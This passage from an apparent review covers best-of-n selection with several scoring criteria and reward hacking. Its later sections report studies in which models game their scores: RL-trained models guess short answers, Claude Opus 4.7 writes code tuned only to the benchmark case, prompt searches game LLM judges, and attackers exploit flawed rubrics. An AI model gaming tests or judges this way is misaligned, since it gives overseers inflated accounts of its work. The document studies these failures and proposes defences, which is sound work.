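Khattar and colleagues counted missed unsafe choices using the 40 easier cases and the runs with noisy positions. They had saved all 75 candidates at every decision and scored each one again in the accurate simulator. They applied the gate to the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 saved candidates. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because the situations, the candidates' scores and the rule stayed the same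 as n changed.

The 60 cases produced about 20,000 decisions, so the 40 cases probably produced about 13,000. On that estimate, the share of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from about 0.7% to 1.2%. Part of the increase may come from the counting method, which excluded decisions in which no candidate looked safe. There were 268 of these at n = 5 and none at n = 75, so the count at n = 75 also included situations that were probably more dangerous than average.

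The paper concludes that no rule based on the scorer's own predictions can filter out missed choices. That seems too strong, because a rule could require a safety margin. If predicted positions are typically wrong by 10 centimetres, a rule that requires 20 centimetres of predicted clearance would reject many movements that only just look safe. It would also leave fewer candidates, and it couldn't use the paper's safety score, which counts violations and doesn't measure clearance.

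The replay doesn't show how safe a robot with this gate would be. The robot would avoid every accepted violation, but its movements would lead to situations that differ from the saved ones. Khattar and colleagues did not run the robot with the gate.

The multi-criteria rule was also tested with soft selection at n = 75, using equal weights and four levels of sharpness. When the arm was too weak, the best level raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the arm was too strong, a different level raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy positions, the gain was about 1 point. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection under both arm errors.

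These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the best of four levels was chosen on the same cases used to measure them. Still, 53.0% is higher than the 49.8% for ordinary best-of-75 with the accurate simulator. The difference could be due to chance, or a score that looks only five steps ahead may be a poor guide when followed strictly, even without added errors.

### Weights fitted to graded examples

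Instead of choosing weights by judgement, an operator can fit them to candidates with trusted grades. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* does this as follows:

1. Draw candidates for about 200 prompts, and have every scorer score them.
2. Give each candidate a trusted grade, for example by checking its answer against the known one.
3. Start with equal weights and calculate the average grade that soft selection by the weighted sum would achieve.
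4. Adjust the weights repeatedly in the direction that raises this average.

The weights may become negative. In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about images, and an artificial second scorer picked the right answer with a set accuracy. When that accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the rate of guessing, the scorer's fitted weight became negative because its preference was evidence against an answer. On 4,041 questions not used in the fitting, combining the two sources generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

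A second experiment used the GSM8K mathematics problems. One of four small language models generated up to 200 candidates per problem, and all four scored each candidate by the probability they assigned to its text. The table gives percent accuracy on 1,119 other problems, averaged over sets of 20 to 200 candidates.

| Generator | Single draw | Equal weights | Best ordinary best-of-n | Fitted weights |
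|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

For each generator, every rule used the same scoring models, so the differences come from how the rules used the scores. Fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points for the three weaker generators. They beat ordinary best-of-n with the best single scorer by only 1 to 3 points, although identifying that scorer would also require graded examples. With candidates from Gemma or Qwen2, the fit gave most of the weight to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models. When Phi-3.5-mini generated the candidates, fitting the weights did not help.

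The paper also tries a shortcut that needs no repeated adjustment. For every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, it takes the difference between their scores from each scorer. If μ is the list of average differences and Σ is their covariance matrix, the weights are

ω = Σ⁻¹μ.

A scorer then gets a high weight if it separates right from wrong answers well and its errors differ from those of the other scorers. If the score differences are normally distributed, these weights order the largest possible share of pairs correctly. In practice, the shortcut came close to the fitted weights for three generators but failed for Gemma, with 43.4% accuracy, slightly below that of a single draw. This was probably because the score differences were so strongly correlated that small errors in estimating Σ changed the weights greatly.

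All these scorers estimate whether an answer is right, so they form an ensemble. The results support fitting weights when there is one trusted grade to fit them to, but they don't show what happens when an operator must weigh safety against usefulness.

The robot experiment comes closer to that. Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights for each kind of error to maximize the average score in the accurate simulator, where safety and progress again counted equally. For the two arm errors, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. For noisy positions, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 cases. The table shows how results at n = 75 changed when soft selection used the fitted weights instead of equal ones.

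| Error in the scorer | Fitted weights (safety, progress) | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 0 and 8.4 | 45.5% to 47.7% | 8.5% to 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 6.8 and 5.4 | 54.2% to 48.8% | 3.2% to 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 5.8 and 12.1 | 52.3% to 53.9% | 5.4% to 4.4% |

When the arm was too weak, refitting the weights made both measures worse. The final fit used only 90 decisions from three cases, and those cases may not have resembled the other 57. The fitted version also selected less sharply, because it left out the scaling that the equal-weight version applied to the scores. By the paper's figures, a given lead in progress counted almost four times as much in the equal-weight version as in the fitted one. Some of the loss may therefore come from less sharp selection rather than from the balance between the criteria.

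When object positions were noisy, the fitted weight on the safety score was zero. If positions are wrong by 10 centimetres, a prediction that the arm will touch something is unreliable, so ignoring it did not lower the average that the fit was maximising. Violations then rose slightly. Anyone who puts safety first should treat a fitted weight of zero as a sign that the safety score needs fixing.

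In the tasks near human hands, where ordinary best-of-n had declined, the fitted weights reached 86% safe completion at n = 75, compared with 68% for soft selection with equal weights. But Khattar and colleagues had singled out this group because of that decline, and across all 57 cases with the same error the gain was under 2 points.

### Thresholds against weights in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) bases its case for thresholds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which holds that people often pursue one main goal and require only that everything else be good enough. The paper first tests whether there is a harmlessness score above which answers are good enough. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 answers per prompt, a reward model scored them on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring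 above −12 to be harmless. Almost one in ten answers that pass a threshold of −12 could therefore still be harmful, which is too many for some uses.

The paper's method, SITAlign, doesn't choose among finished answers. It steers the generator while it writes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes ten likely next tokens and estimates how the finished answer would score on each criterion if the generator continued from there. With Q₁ for the estimate on the main criterion and Q₂ for the other, it chooses a token with probability proportional to

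(the generator's probability) × exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β).

The number β controls how far the method may depart from the generator. The weight λ is zero if the expected score on the second criterion already meets its threshold. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to reach the threshold, though in practice this value is approximated. SITAlign therefore also uses a weighted sum, but it resets the weight at every step. Its threshold applies to the expected score, so a single answer can still fall below it, which a gate on finished candidates would prevent.

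The tests compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding, which keeps the weights fixed. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers beat or tied with a baseline model's. When harmlessness had to meet a threshold, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than multi-objective decoding's. The improvement was about 10% with humour as the second criterion. SITAlign also did better on summary quality when the threshold applied to faithfulness.

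These results don't show that thresholds are the better rule. The thresholds were set to target a 50% win-or-tie rate on harmlessness, and fixed weights exceeded that rate, so the two methods made different trade-offs. A smaller fixed weight on harmlessness might have matched SITAlign's helpfulness. A fair comparison would hold harmlessness equal. The two methods also chose from different candidates, because each generates its own answers.

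In the paper's tests, as the threshold rose, harmlessness improved at first and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. An operator might stop raising a threshold for this reason. The paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce reward hacking.

### Images chosen by several scores

Best-of-n works with images much as it does with text, because a diffusion model produces a new image from each new random starting point. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) selected images from the generator FLUX.1-dev with three scores. The first predicts how attractive people find an image and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image fits the prompt. ImageReward, trained on people's ratings and rankings, covers both and also harmlessness. They also used a fourth score, each candidate's average rank across the three,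 which gives the same order as Borda points.

The table below shows the scores of the images selected for 200 varied prompts, with a budget of about 96 images per prompt. The last column is a grade out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that was not used in the selection.

| Selected by | Attractiveness | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Independent grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
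| Attractiveness | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting images for either attractiveness or fit to the prompt made the other slightly worse. Selecting by average rank avoided both losses. It kept about half of the gain that each of those two scores achieved alone, and about 70% of ImageReward's gain. It also had the highest independent grade, but its lead over ImageReward was about 1 point, with one image per prompt, and could be due to chance.

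On a second set of prompts, which tests whether an image has the right colours, shapes and arrangement of objects, average rank did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories. On shapes, average rank scored 0.596 and ImageReward 0.627, compared with 0.519 without selection. Selecting by attractiveness lowered the scores in five of the six categories, so giving it a third of the weight in the average probably reduced accuracy. Including a criterion that the user doesn't care about makes the choice worse, even if its score is accurate.

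The scorers changed across these rows, while the generator and search size stayed the same. Ma and colleagues did not test other ways of combining the same three scores, so the results support using several scores on general prompts but do not show that combining them by rank works better than using weights or gates.

They also found a loss of variety, which can't be detected by scoring images one at a time. In a simpler test, they kept the images that a classifier most confidently recognised as the requested kind of object. The selected images were easier to recognise but less varied, because typical examples get higher confidence scores. Someone who needs a varied collection has to measure variety across the whole set.

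### Molecules within the range of the predictors

In drug design, each criterion usually has its own trained predictor, and a generator can satisfy all the predictors with a molecule unlike any in their training data. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) set a threshold for the reliability of each prediction instead of for the predicted property. They measured reliability by a molecule's Tanimoto similarity to the nearest molecule in the predictor's training data. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

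A molecule scores the weighted geometric mean of its predicted properties if it passes every similarity gate, and zero if it fails any. One test applied this rule to drugs that block EGFR, a protein that some cancers depend on, with three criteria: activity against the protein, stability in the body, and ability to pass through membranes. The minimum similarities to each predictor's training data were 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, respectively. A molecule with similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 would therefore score zero, however good its predicted properties, because it is too unlike the molecules used to train the membrane predictor.

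Minimums that are too high may exclude every molecule, and minimums that are too low have no effect. The program DyRAMO searches for suitable values. In each round, it sets the minimums, runs the generator, and multiplies a measure of how strict the minimums were by the average reward of the best 10% of molecules. It uses the results to choose the next values. After 40 rounds this score reached about 0.38, while scores for randomly chosen values stayed between 0 and 0.2.

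Without the gates, the generator produced molecules with excellent predictions that looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With the gates, many had a structural core typical of such drugs. That alone is weak evidence, because the gates require similarity to known molecules. Better evidence is that the generator still produced one approved drug, gefitinib, after the approved drugs were removed from the training data. In another test, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed 777 molecules that resembled training molecules for other properties, and the generator rediscovered some that laboratories had already found to be active.

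The gates evidently let good molecules through, but the new designs were not tested in a laboratory. The researchers also warn that a small structural change can sometimes alter a molecule's activity drastically, and similarity is then a poor guide to reliability. With 13 properties instead of three, most of the minimums had to be low.

The reward guides what the generator builds next, so the runs with and without gates produced different candidates. The experiment therefore tests a whole search process rather than selection from a fixed set.

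### Protein filters checked in the laboratory

Designers of binders, proteins made to attach to a chosen target, select from fixed sets. A program can generate thousands of designs, and the designers filter them by the output of structure predictors to choose which ones a laboratory makes. Laboratories have published many results, so researchers can compare new filters on the same old designs, whose outcomes are known. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, for example, ran 3,766 tested designs for 15 targets through the same set of predictors and calculated over 200 features for each design.

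Filters that look strict can still pass many designs that fail. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* uses a filter with three requirements: high confidence in the predicted structure, a small expected error where the two proteins meet, and close agreement between the predicted and intended structures. Earlier researchers had checked this filter against laboratory results for 11 design problems and found high false positive rates. One reason may be that all three measures come from the same predictor, AlphaFold 3, so a single prediction error can make a design look better on all of them.

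Designs that pass the filters can also share a fault that the filters don't measure. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* reports that binders from one generator contained unusually large amounts of the amino acid alanine. The researchers reason that this causes loosely packed contact surfaces and weak binding, even in designs that pass the recommended checks. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, the first round of designs for these proteins, which are built from repeated units, also had high confidence scores but did poorly in the laboratory, and the researchers revised their filters.

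Fixed thresholds also discard good designs. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* applied two published thresholds to nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that were known to bind. One would have discarded up to 25% of them and the other up to 75%, depending on the target and the predictor. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* notes that the metrics that predict success differ between targets. A threshold that worked for one target may therefore need adjusting for the next.

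A gate that rejects most of the good candidates may still be worth using when designs are cheap and laboratory tests are expensive. Suppose 11% of designs bind, about the same share as in a public collection of 3,532 tested designs, and a gate keeps 25% of those that bind and 5% of the rest. About 38% of the designs that pass will bind. With room for 100 tests, the gate raises the expected number of binders from 11 to 38, but the designer must generate about 1,400 designs to get 100 that pass, so the gate is a poor choice when few designs are available.

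The AI company Anthropic used that collection as a benchmark and reports state-of-the-art filtering from combining the scores of two structure predictors. It then published laboratory outcomes for 1,320 new designs against 15 targets, including failed attempts. However, *Beyond Structure and Affinity* re-analysed two design competitions, with 11,984 and 603 entries, and concluded that structure and predicted binding strength do not reliably show which designs will succeed.

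Reported success rates for different filters are hard to compare because studies use different predictors, thresholds and definitions of success. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common benchmark for this reason. Tests on past designs can also understate how useful a measure would be on unfiltered output from the generator. If the measure was already used to choose which designs to make, it varies little among the designs tested.

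### Developers' experience with many metrics

The same choice among criteria arises in two tools for improving programs or prompts, which select candidates to keep and modify. Their documentation describes what developers have learned from using them, but includes no experiments or figures that others could check.

Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* is a guide to AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to raise their scores. The guide recommends at most three to five metrics. With more, almost every program beats the others on at least one metric, so a Pareto comparison rules out almost none of them, and the system spends most of its time on programs that do well on trivial or noisy metrics. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the Pareto front grows quickly with the number of criteria.

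The guide also describes a case with five benchmarks. The system could overfit to some of them when it received a separate score for each, and using a single total generalized better to new benchmarks. With separate scores, a program that is lucky or overfitted on one benchmark keeps its place. Using a total reduces that program's advantage to a fifth. Google Cloud adds that weighted totals are easier to understand and debug.

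The second tool, GEPA, keeps the best candidate for each "key", which can be a test example, a criterion or a combination of the two. It then picks a candidate to modify, with a probability proportional to the number of keys on which the candidate is best. GEPA's *Candidate Selection Strategies* gives an example with two criteria, shown here with their average:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Speed | Average |
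|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If the keys are the two criteria, GEPA picks A and B half the time each and never picks C, even though C is on the Pareto front and has the highest average. The developers accept this because the rule is quick to compute and works well when there are many keys, since a balanced candidate is then likely to be best on a few of them. For problems with few criteria, they suggest picking at random from the whole Pareto front, which would include C.

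Using many keys also limits how much a candidate can gain by gaming one of them. If each of 100 keys has a different best candidate, one that comes top on a single key through an inflated score has a 1% chance of being picked. With two keys, the chance is 50%. Both tools use these rules to choose material for further rewriting, where keeping a few odd candidates does little harm and may lead to something useful. Best-of-n gives its choice straight to the user, so a rule that suits these tools may too often pick candidates that score well on one key and poorly on others.

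## When the generator adapts to the score

The calculations so far assume a fixed generator. An operator can draw more candidates or change the selection rule, but each candidate is as likely to be an exploit as before. In practice the generator often changes in response to the score, and exploits can then become much more common. Four situations need different treatment:

- The generator is fixed and has no information about the score. This is plain best-of-n, where exploits turn up only by chance.
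- Developers have trained the generator on the score, so high-scoring outputs have become more common, whether or not they are good.
- The generator's parameters are fixed, but during a search it receives scores, a rubric or comments on earlier attempts, and writes new attempts in response.
- Several producers submit candidates, and each of them gains when the system selects theirs.

A single system can combine several of these. In a sequence Wahi describes, a developer revises a prompt until the outputs score well, uses best-of-n to pick the highest-scoring outputs, and trains the next generator on them. A shortcut that raised the score at the first step can then end up in the new generator's parameters.

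### What happens when exploits become more common

In the earlier example, a share q of outputs are worthless exploits with the top score, and the winner's expected quality is (1 − q)ⁿ × n/(n + 1). Suppose adaptation raises q from 0.001 to 0.05. The best n falls from 31 to 4, and expected quality at the best n falls from 0.94 to 0.65. An operator who keeps drawing 31 candidates gets an expected quality of 0.20, less than half that of a single draw. Even a rise to q = 0.01 lowers expected quality at n = 31 to 0.71.

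Training usually improves ordinary outputs too, which can hide the damage. Suppose the quality of ordinary outputs now ranges evenly from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, while 5% of outputs are exploits. A single draw then averages 0.71, up from 0.50 before training, so training would look successful in a test on single outputs. But best-of-31 still averages only 0.20. Even at the best n, which is now 2, expected quality is 0.75, so the system was better with the old generator and 31 candidates.

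Adaptation can change how common exploits are, so an operator should repeat the audit of high-scoring outputs and re-estimate the best n whenever the generator or its prompt changes.

### Training and selecting with the same score

Using the same score to train the generator and to select from its candidates applies the score's errors twice. In the example, best-of-31 returns an exploit 3% of the time before training and 80% after. The KL formula doesn't reflect this increase, because it gives about 2.5 nats for 31 candidates in both cases. Wahi points out that this bound is relative to the generator that drew the candidates, not the one the developer started with.

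A high score also becomes weaker evidence of quality. Among outputs that score above 0.95 in the example, exploits make up 2% before training and 51% after it. The score still ranks outputs exactly as it did before, but training has made the generator produce more exploits that score highly.

Even without exploits, selecting by a score may add little if the generator has already been trained on that score. If a developer trains a model on a set of unit tests until 95% of its programs pass, selecting with the same tests can only remove the failing 5%.

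Errors that depend on the output itself, such as a preference for confident wording, can accumulate in this way. If a judge's grades instead vary at random each time it reads the same answer, the generator cannot learn to exploit that variation, and selecting with the same judge can still pick out better answers.

### Training on several rewards

When developers train a generator on several criteria, it can learn a shortcut from the way they combine the rewards. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

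The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on problems not used in training. The second column is the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts. The Pareto-based rule is adapted from a method for image generators, and the anchored rule is Li and colleagues' own.

| Reward used in training | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
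|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.0% | 479 | 0.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 4.3% |
| Average of the two | 13.8% | 9 | 11.9% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 9 | 12.5% |
| Pareto-based | 15.1% | 9 | 13.7% |
| Anchored on correctness | 45.3% | 220 | 16.4% |

With the average, the minimum and the Pareto-based rule, the models stopped working through problems and guessed an answer. The second column is also the accuracy that best-of-4 would reach with a perfect checker, so no selection rule could have recovered what these three models lost.

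Li and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why the average fails. Suppose a bare guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, while a worked solution is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. The total reward averages 1.10 for the guess and 1.01 for the worked solution. They prove that, in this model, the generator ends up producing only guesses, even if it starts out writing mostly worked solutions. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some reward for satisfying just one of them.

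That theorem doesn't cover the minimum rule, because a short wrong answer gets no reward. But a long correct answer also gets no reward, so the model isn't rewarded for learning to solve problems until it can solve them briefly, whereas guessing brings some reward immediately. The result was poor even by the rule's own standard, with only 12.5% of answers both correct and short, compared with 16.4% under the anchored rule.

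The anchored rule gives no reward for a wrong answer, half the reward for a correct long one, and the full reward for a correct short one. Qwen3-4B, a larger model, solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts when trained with this rule, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone and 20% to 22% with the other three rules. It had solved only 7.6% before training, so in this case the other three rules did improve the model, but by far less than was possible.

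Other settings gave less uniform results. When any negative final answer earned the second reward, the average rule led both models to give negative answers almost every time. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the other reward prevented this in the larger model but not in the smaller one. The minimum rule collapsed only in the larger model. A small weight on the second reward can fail because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the second reward separates their scores, and rescaling makes that difference large again.

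To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues first trained the generator briefly on each reward alone and measured how far it moved, since a reward with an easy shortcut should pull the generator far from its usual outputs. On the mathematics problems, it moved 2.8 to 23 times as far with the second reward as with correctness. These ratios compare KL divergences per token from the original model, not changes in accuracy. The procedure picked correctness in every setting they tested, but the second rewards were artificial ones with obvious shortcuts, and they warn that a small movement does not guarantee a trustworthy reward. An operator who already has a reliable test of correctness can skip this step.

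Yuan, Fan and colleagues (September 2026) found the same kind of collapse in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, using three equally weighted rewards for correct answers, the required format and limited length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Each reward measured something the developers wanted, but format and length were easier to satisfy than correctness.

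Their remedy changes the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is behind the others, if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with changing weights. But changing weights did worse on the other criteria, with only 70% of answers following the format, compared with 94% under fixed weights. Equal weighting doesn't always lead to collapse. With another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed, equal weights and to 18.6% with changing weights.

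This method does not require knowing which reward matters most, which is convenient but risky. In Li and colleagues' test with negative answers, fewer than 1% of the original model's answers were negative, so a rule that favours lagging rewards would probably have started by giving more weight to the faulty reward.

A score that can be gamed does much less harm when it selects from fixed candidates than when it trains the generator. If best-of-n ranks answers by the sum of correctness and brevity, a short, correct answer wins whenever one is available, and a short wrong answer only ties with a long correct one. The same sum can ruin a generator in training because each round changes which candidates are available in the next.

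### Searches with feedback

A model can also adapt without any change to its parameters. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write fast programs for the graphics chip of an Apple computer. There were 10 scientific tasks and 12 cryptographic ones, and each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds:

1. The model receives the task specification, the best program so far, and detailed feedback on its last attempt.
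2. It writes a new program.
3. The system runs the program on a few known configurations, such as particular problem sizes.
4. The new program replaces the old one if it is correct and faster on these configurations.

After each search, Gallego tested the final program once on a configuration the search had not used. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not show a comparable gain on the new one, even though nobody had asked the models to game the test.

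He attributes nine of the failures to programs tuned to the measured configurations at the expense of others. In one cryptographic task, a parameter d equalled 2 in every measured configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program that ran highly tuned code when d was 2 and a slow general method otherwise. In its explanation, the model referred to d = 2 as "the benchmark case". The program was 8.1 times as fast as the starting program on the measured configurations, but 0.9 times as fast on the new one, where d was 3.

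Two more programs gave wrong results on the new configuration, including one that had become 36.5 times as fast on the configurations that were measured. Three relied on a strategy that suited only the measured data. The last two failures were harmless because the new configuration was already at the hardware's limit, so no program could have run much faster.

The count of 16 also misses some cases. The specifications of three of the 12 cryptographic tasks mistakenly disclosed the final-test configuration. Four winning programs contained special code for it and passed. Gallego then repeated these three tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, this special code disappeared, and one of GPT-5.5's programs ran at 0.7 times the starting speed on the final test, down from 2.3 times. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, so the leak had affected how some programs passed more than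 how many passed.

Searching the code for suspicious conditions catches only some of these cases. One program had no such condition, yet ran at a third of the starting speed on the new configuration. The model had rewritten a shared routine that the measured configurations used three times per thread. The new configuration used it 15 times per thread, and this exhausted the chip's fast memory.

The study used one chip and one search for each pairing of task and model, so the 30% failure rate is uncertain. The controlled test varied only the disclosure, so it can't show how much the detailed feedback added to plain selection. The other 37 gains did carry over, and some were large.

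Feedback from a language-model judge can lead to a similar result. Wahi reports a case, first described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), from a production system that looks for defects. An automatic search revised the system's prompt so that its explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision (the share of reported defects that were real) did not change.

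This is one author's account of a system he worked on, not a controlled experiment. The system may also have found more of the real defects even though its precision didn't change. Still, the example shows how a short, readable instruction can raise a score on every later request. With best-of-n and a fixed prompt, the favoured wording would have had to appear by chance each time.

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), searching for better prompts raised the scores of four models on 2,541 legal questions by about 3 to 7 points out of 100. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so we can't tell from the gains alone whether the legal answers were better or were better suited to the judge.

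### The same rubrics with and without an adversary

The damage a flawed rubric does depends heavily on whether the generator can read it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that demand a firm conclusion from documents that do not support one. An honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient or contradictory.

In the main test, one model wrote a scoring rubric for each question. A second model, the attacker, read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, whether or not it was honest. A third model used the rubric to grade the attacker's answer and an honest one. A verifying model then checked the attacker's answer against a list of claims that the documents did not support. Qin and colleagues counted the rubric as exploited if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

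One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents gave no such figure. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", based on the mistaken reasoning that no trials meant no chance of a benefit. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. Across 150 questions, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%.

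Qin and colleagues then removed the attacker and ran ordinary best-of-5 on 18 of the 45 hard questions. A model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest rubric score. The selected answer was dishonest 27.8% of the time, compared with the 44.4% that picking at random would have given.

All the remaining failures came from five questions for which none of the five answers was honest, so no selection rule could have done better there. On the other 13 questions, a random pick would have been dishonest about 23% of the time, while the rubric's pick never was, though a different way of breaking ties could have produced a few errors. With only 13 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 20%.

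A rubric that an attacker can easily exploit may therefore still be useful for choosing among a handful of ordinary answers. However, the two tests differ in more than access to the rubric, because the attacker was also told to ignore honesty. A model that reads the rubric while trying to answer well would probably give results between those of the two tests. Five samples are also too few to show what would happen with hundreds.

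The exploitation rates also depend on the verifying model. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and grades the same and changed only the verifier, the rate was 33% with one model, 67% with another and 76% with a third. One of the researchers agreed with the first verifier on 38 of 40 answers, but that was a small sample with one human rater. The comparison of random and rubric-based selection is more reliable than the absolute rates because both used the same answers and verifier.

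### Producers who compete to be selected

When several producers supply the candidates, selection can favour exploits even if no producer sets out to create them. Suppose two companies each submit ten candidates per request and their ordinary outputs are equally good, but 5% of the second company's outputs are exploits. Then 40% of requests contain at least one exploit, and the second company wins all of those. It also wins half of the rest, for a total of about 70% of the selections. If companies are paid per selection, the second company grows, and the first has a reason to copy whatever its rival is doing.

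A producer can also gain by entering the same thing several times. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this on public sites where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered identical copies of a model on Arena, the best known of these sites, and one copy ranked several places above the other.

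Votes are noisy, so each copy gets a slightly different estimate of the same quality. A producer who cares only about its highest-ranked model benefits from the highest estimate. This is the winner's curse again, but now the producer decides how many draws to take. If ten producers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

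Hays and colleagues simulated the effect with published scores from Arena. In some cases, adding one copy moved a model up seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, and for models whose scores were close to many others. The simulation assumed that all users vote according to the same underlying quality scores, which favours the current ranking method.

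Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each producer to rank its own entries in advance. The site then sets each entry's score to the lowest among its own score and the scores of the entries its producer ranked above it. Suppose a producer enters two copies and ranks copy 1 first. If the votes give copy 1 a score of 1,290 and copy 2 a score of 1,310, both end up with 1,290. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps its 1,310 and copy 2 keeps its 1,290. The producer's best score is always copy 1's, so the second copy provides no extra chance at a high score.

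This remedy works even if the site can't detect copies, which producers can disguise with small changes. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, a producer can gain very little by entering anything other than one copy of each distinct model. But the remedy can make the ranking less accurate if producers rank their own models wrongly, which they may do on purpose, for example to protect an openly available model from the unlucky score of a closed one. A variant ignores the producer's order when the votes clearly separate two models.

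The same rule could work in a best-of-n system with several suppliers, if each supplier ranked its own candidates before the system scored them. A simpler rule would let every supplier submit the same number of candidates. Neither rule helps against a supplier that has trained its generator on the selection score.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to select with a different score from the one that trained the generator or guided the search. Suppose again that 5% of outputs exploit the training score. A second score correctly ranks these at the bottom but has exploits of its own, which make up 0.1% of outputs. Best-of-31 with the second score gives an expected quality of 0.94, compared with 0.20 for the training score. This is as good as before the generator adapted, but the calculation assumes that the two scores' errors are unrelated.

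A developer can get a second score by splitting the preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. Aouad and colleagues found that the gain from selection grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so halving 300,000 comparisons would reduce the peak gain by only about 3%. However, the two reward models are likely to share the annotators' preferences, as the earlier tests of ensembles showed. Using a different kind of evidence, such as running a program as well as having a judge read it, gives better protection but takes more work to set up. The protection ends if the developer trains the next generator on the selected outputs, because the second score then also becomes a training score.

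Testing on new examples can reveal improvements that hold only on the old ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used an automatic search to find a better prompt for an LLM judge of clinical notes. The winning prompt wrongly flagged 2 of the 22 correct notes used in development (9.1%), but 49 of 224 new ones (21.9%). A prompt with a true false-alarm rate of 21.9% would do that well on 22 notes about one time in nine by luck, and choosing the best of several prompts makes such a lucky result more likely. The larger test gave a much better estimate but needed ten times as many correct notes.

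A new test is of little use if the model can guess it. Gallego found that problem sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed programs tuned to particular sizes because the models had prepared for powers of two. He recommends testing properties that a model can't look up, such as an unusual distribution of the input data. The test should also measure the quality that matters, which in this case was speed. Eight of the nine programs tuned to the measured configurations gave correct results on the new configuration but ran slower than the starting program, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them. A new test also loses some of its value once its result influences the next revision.

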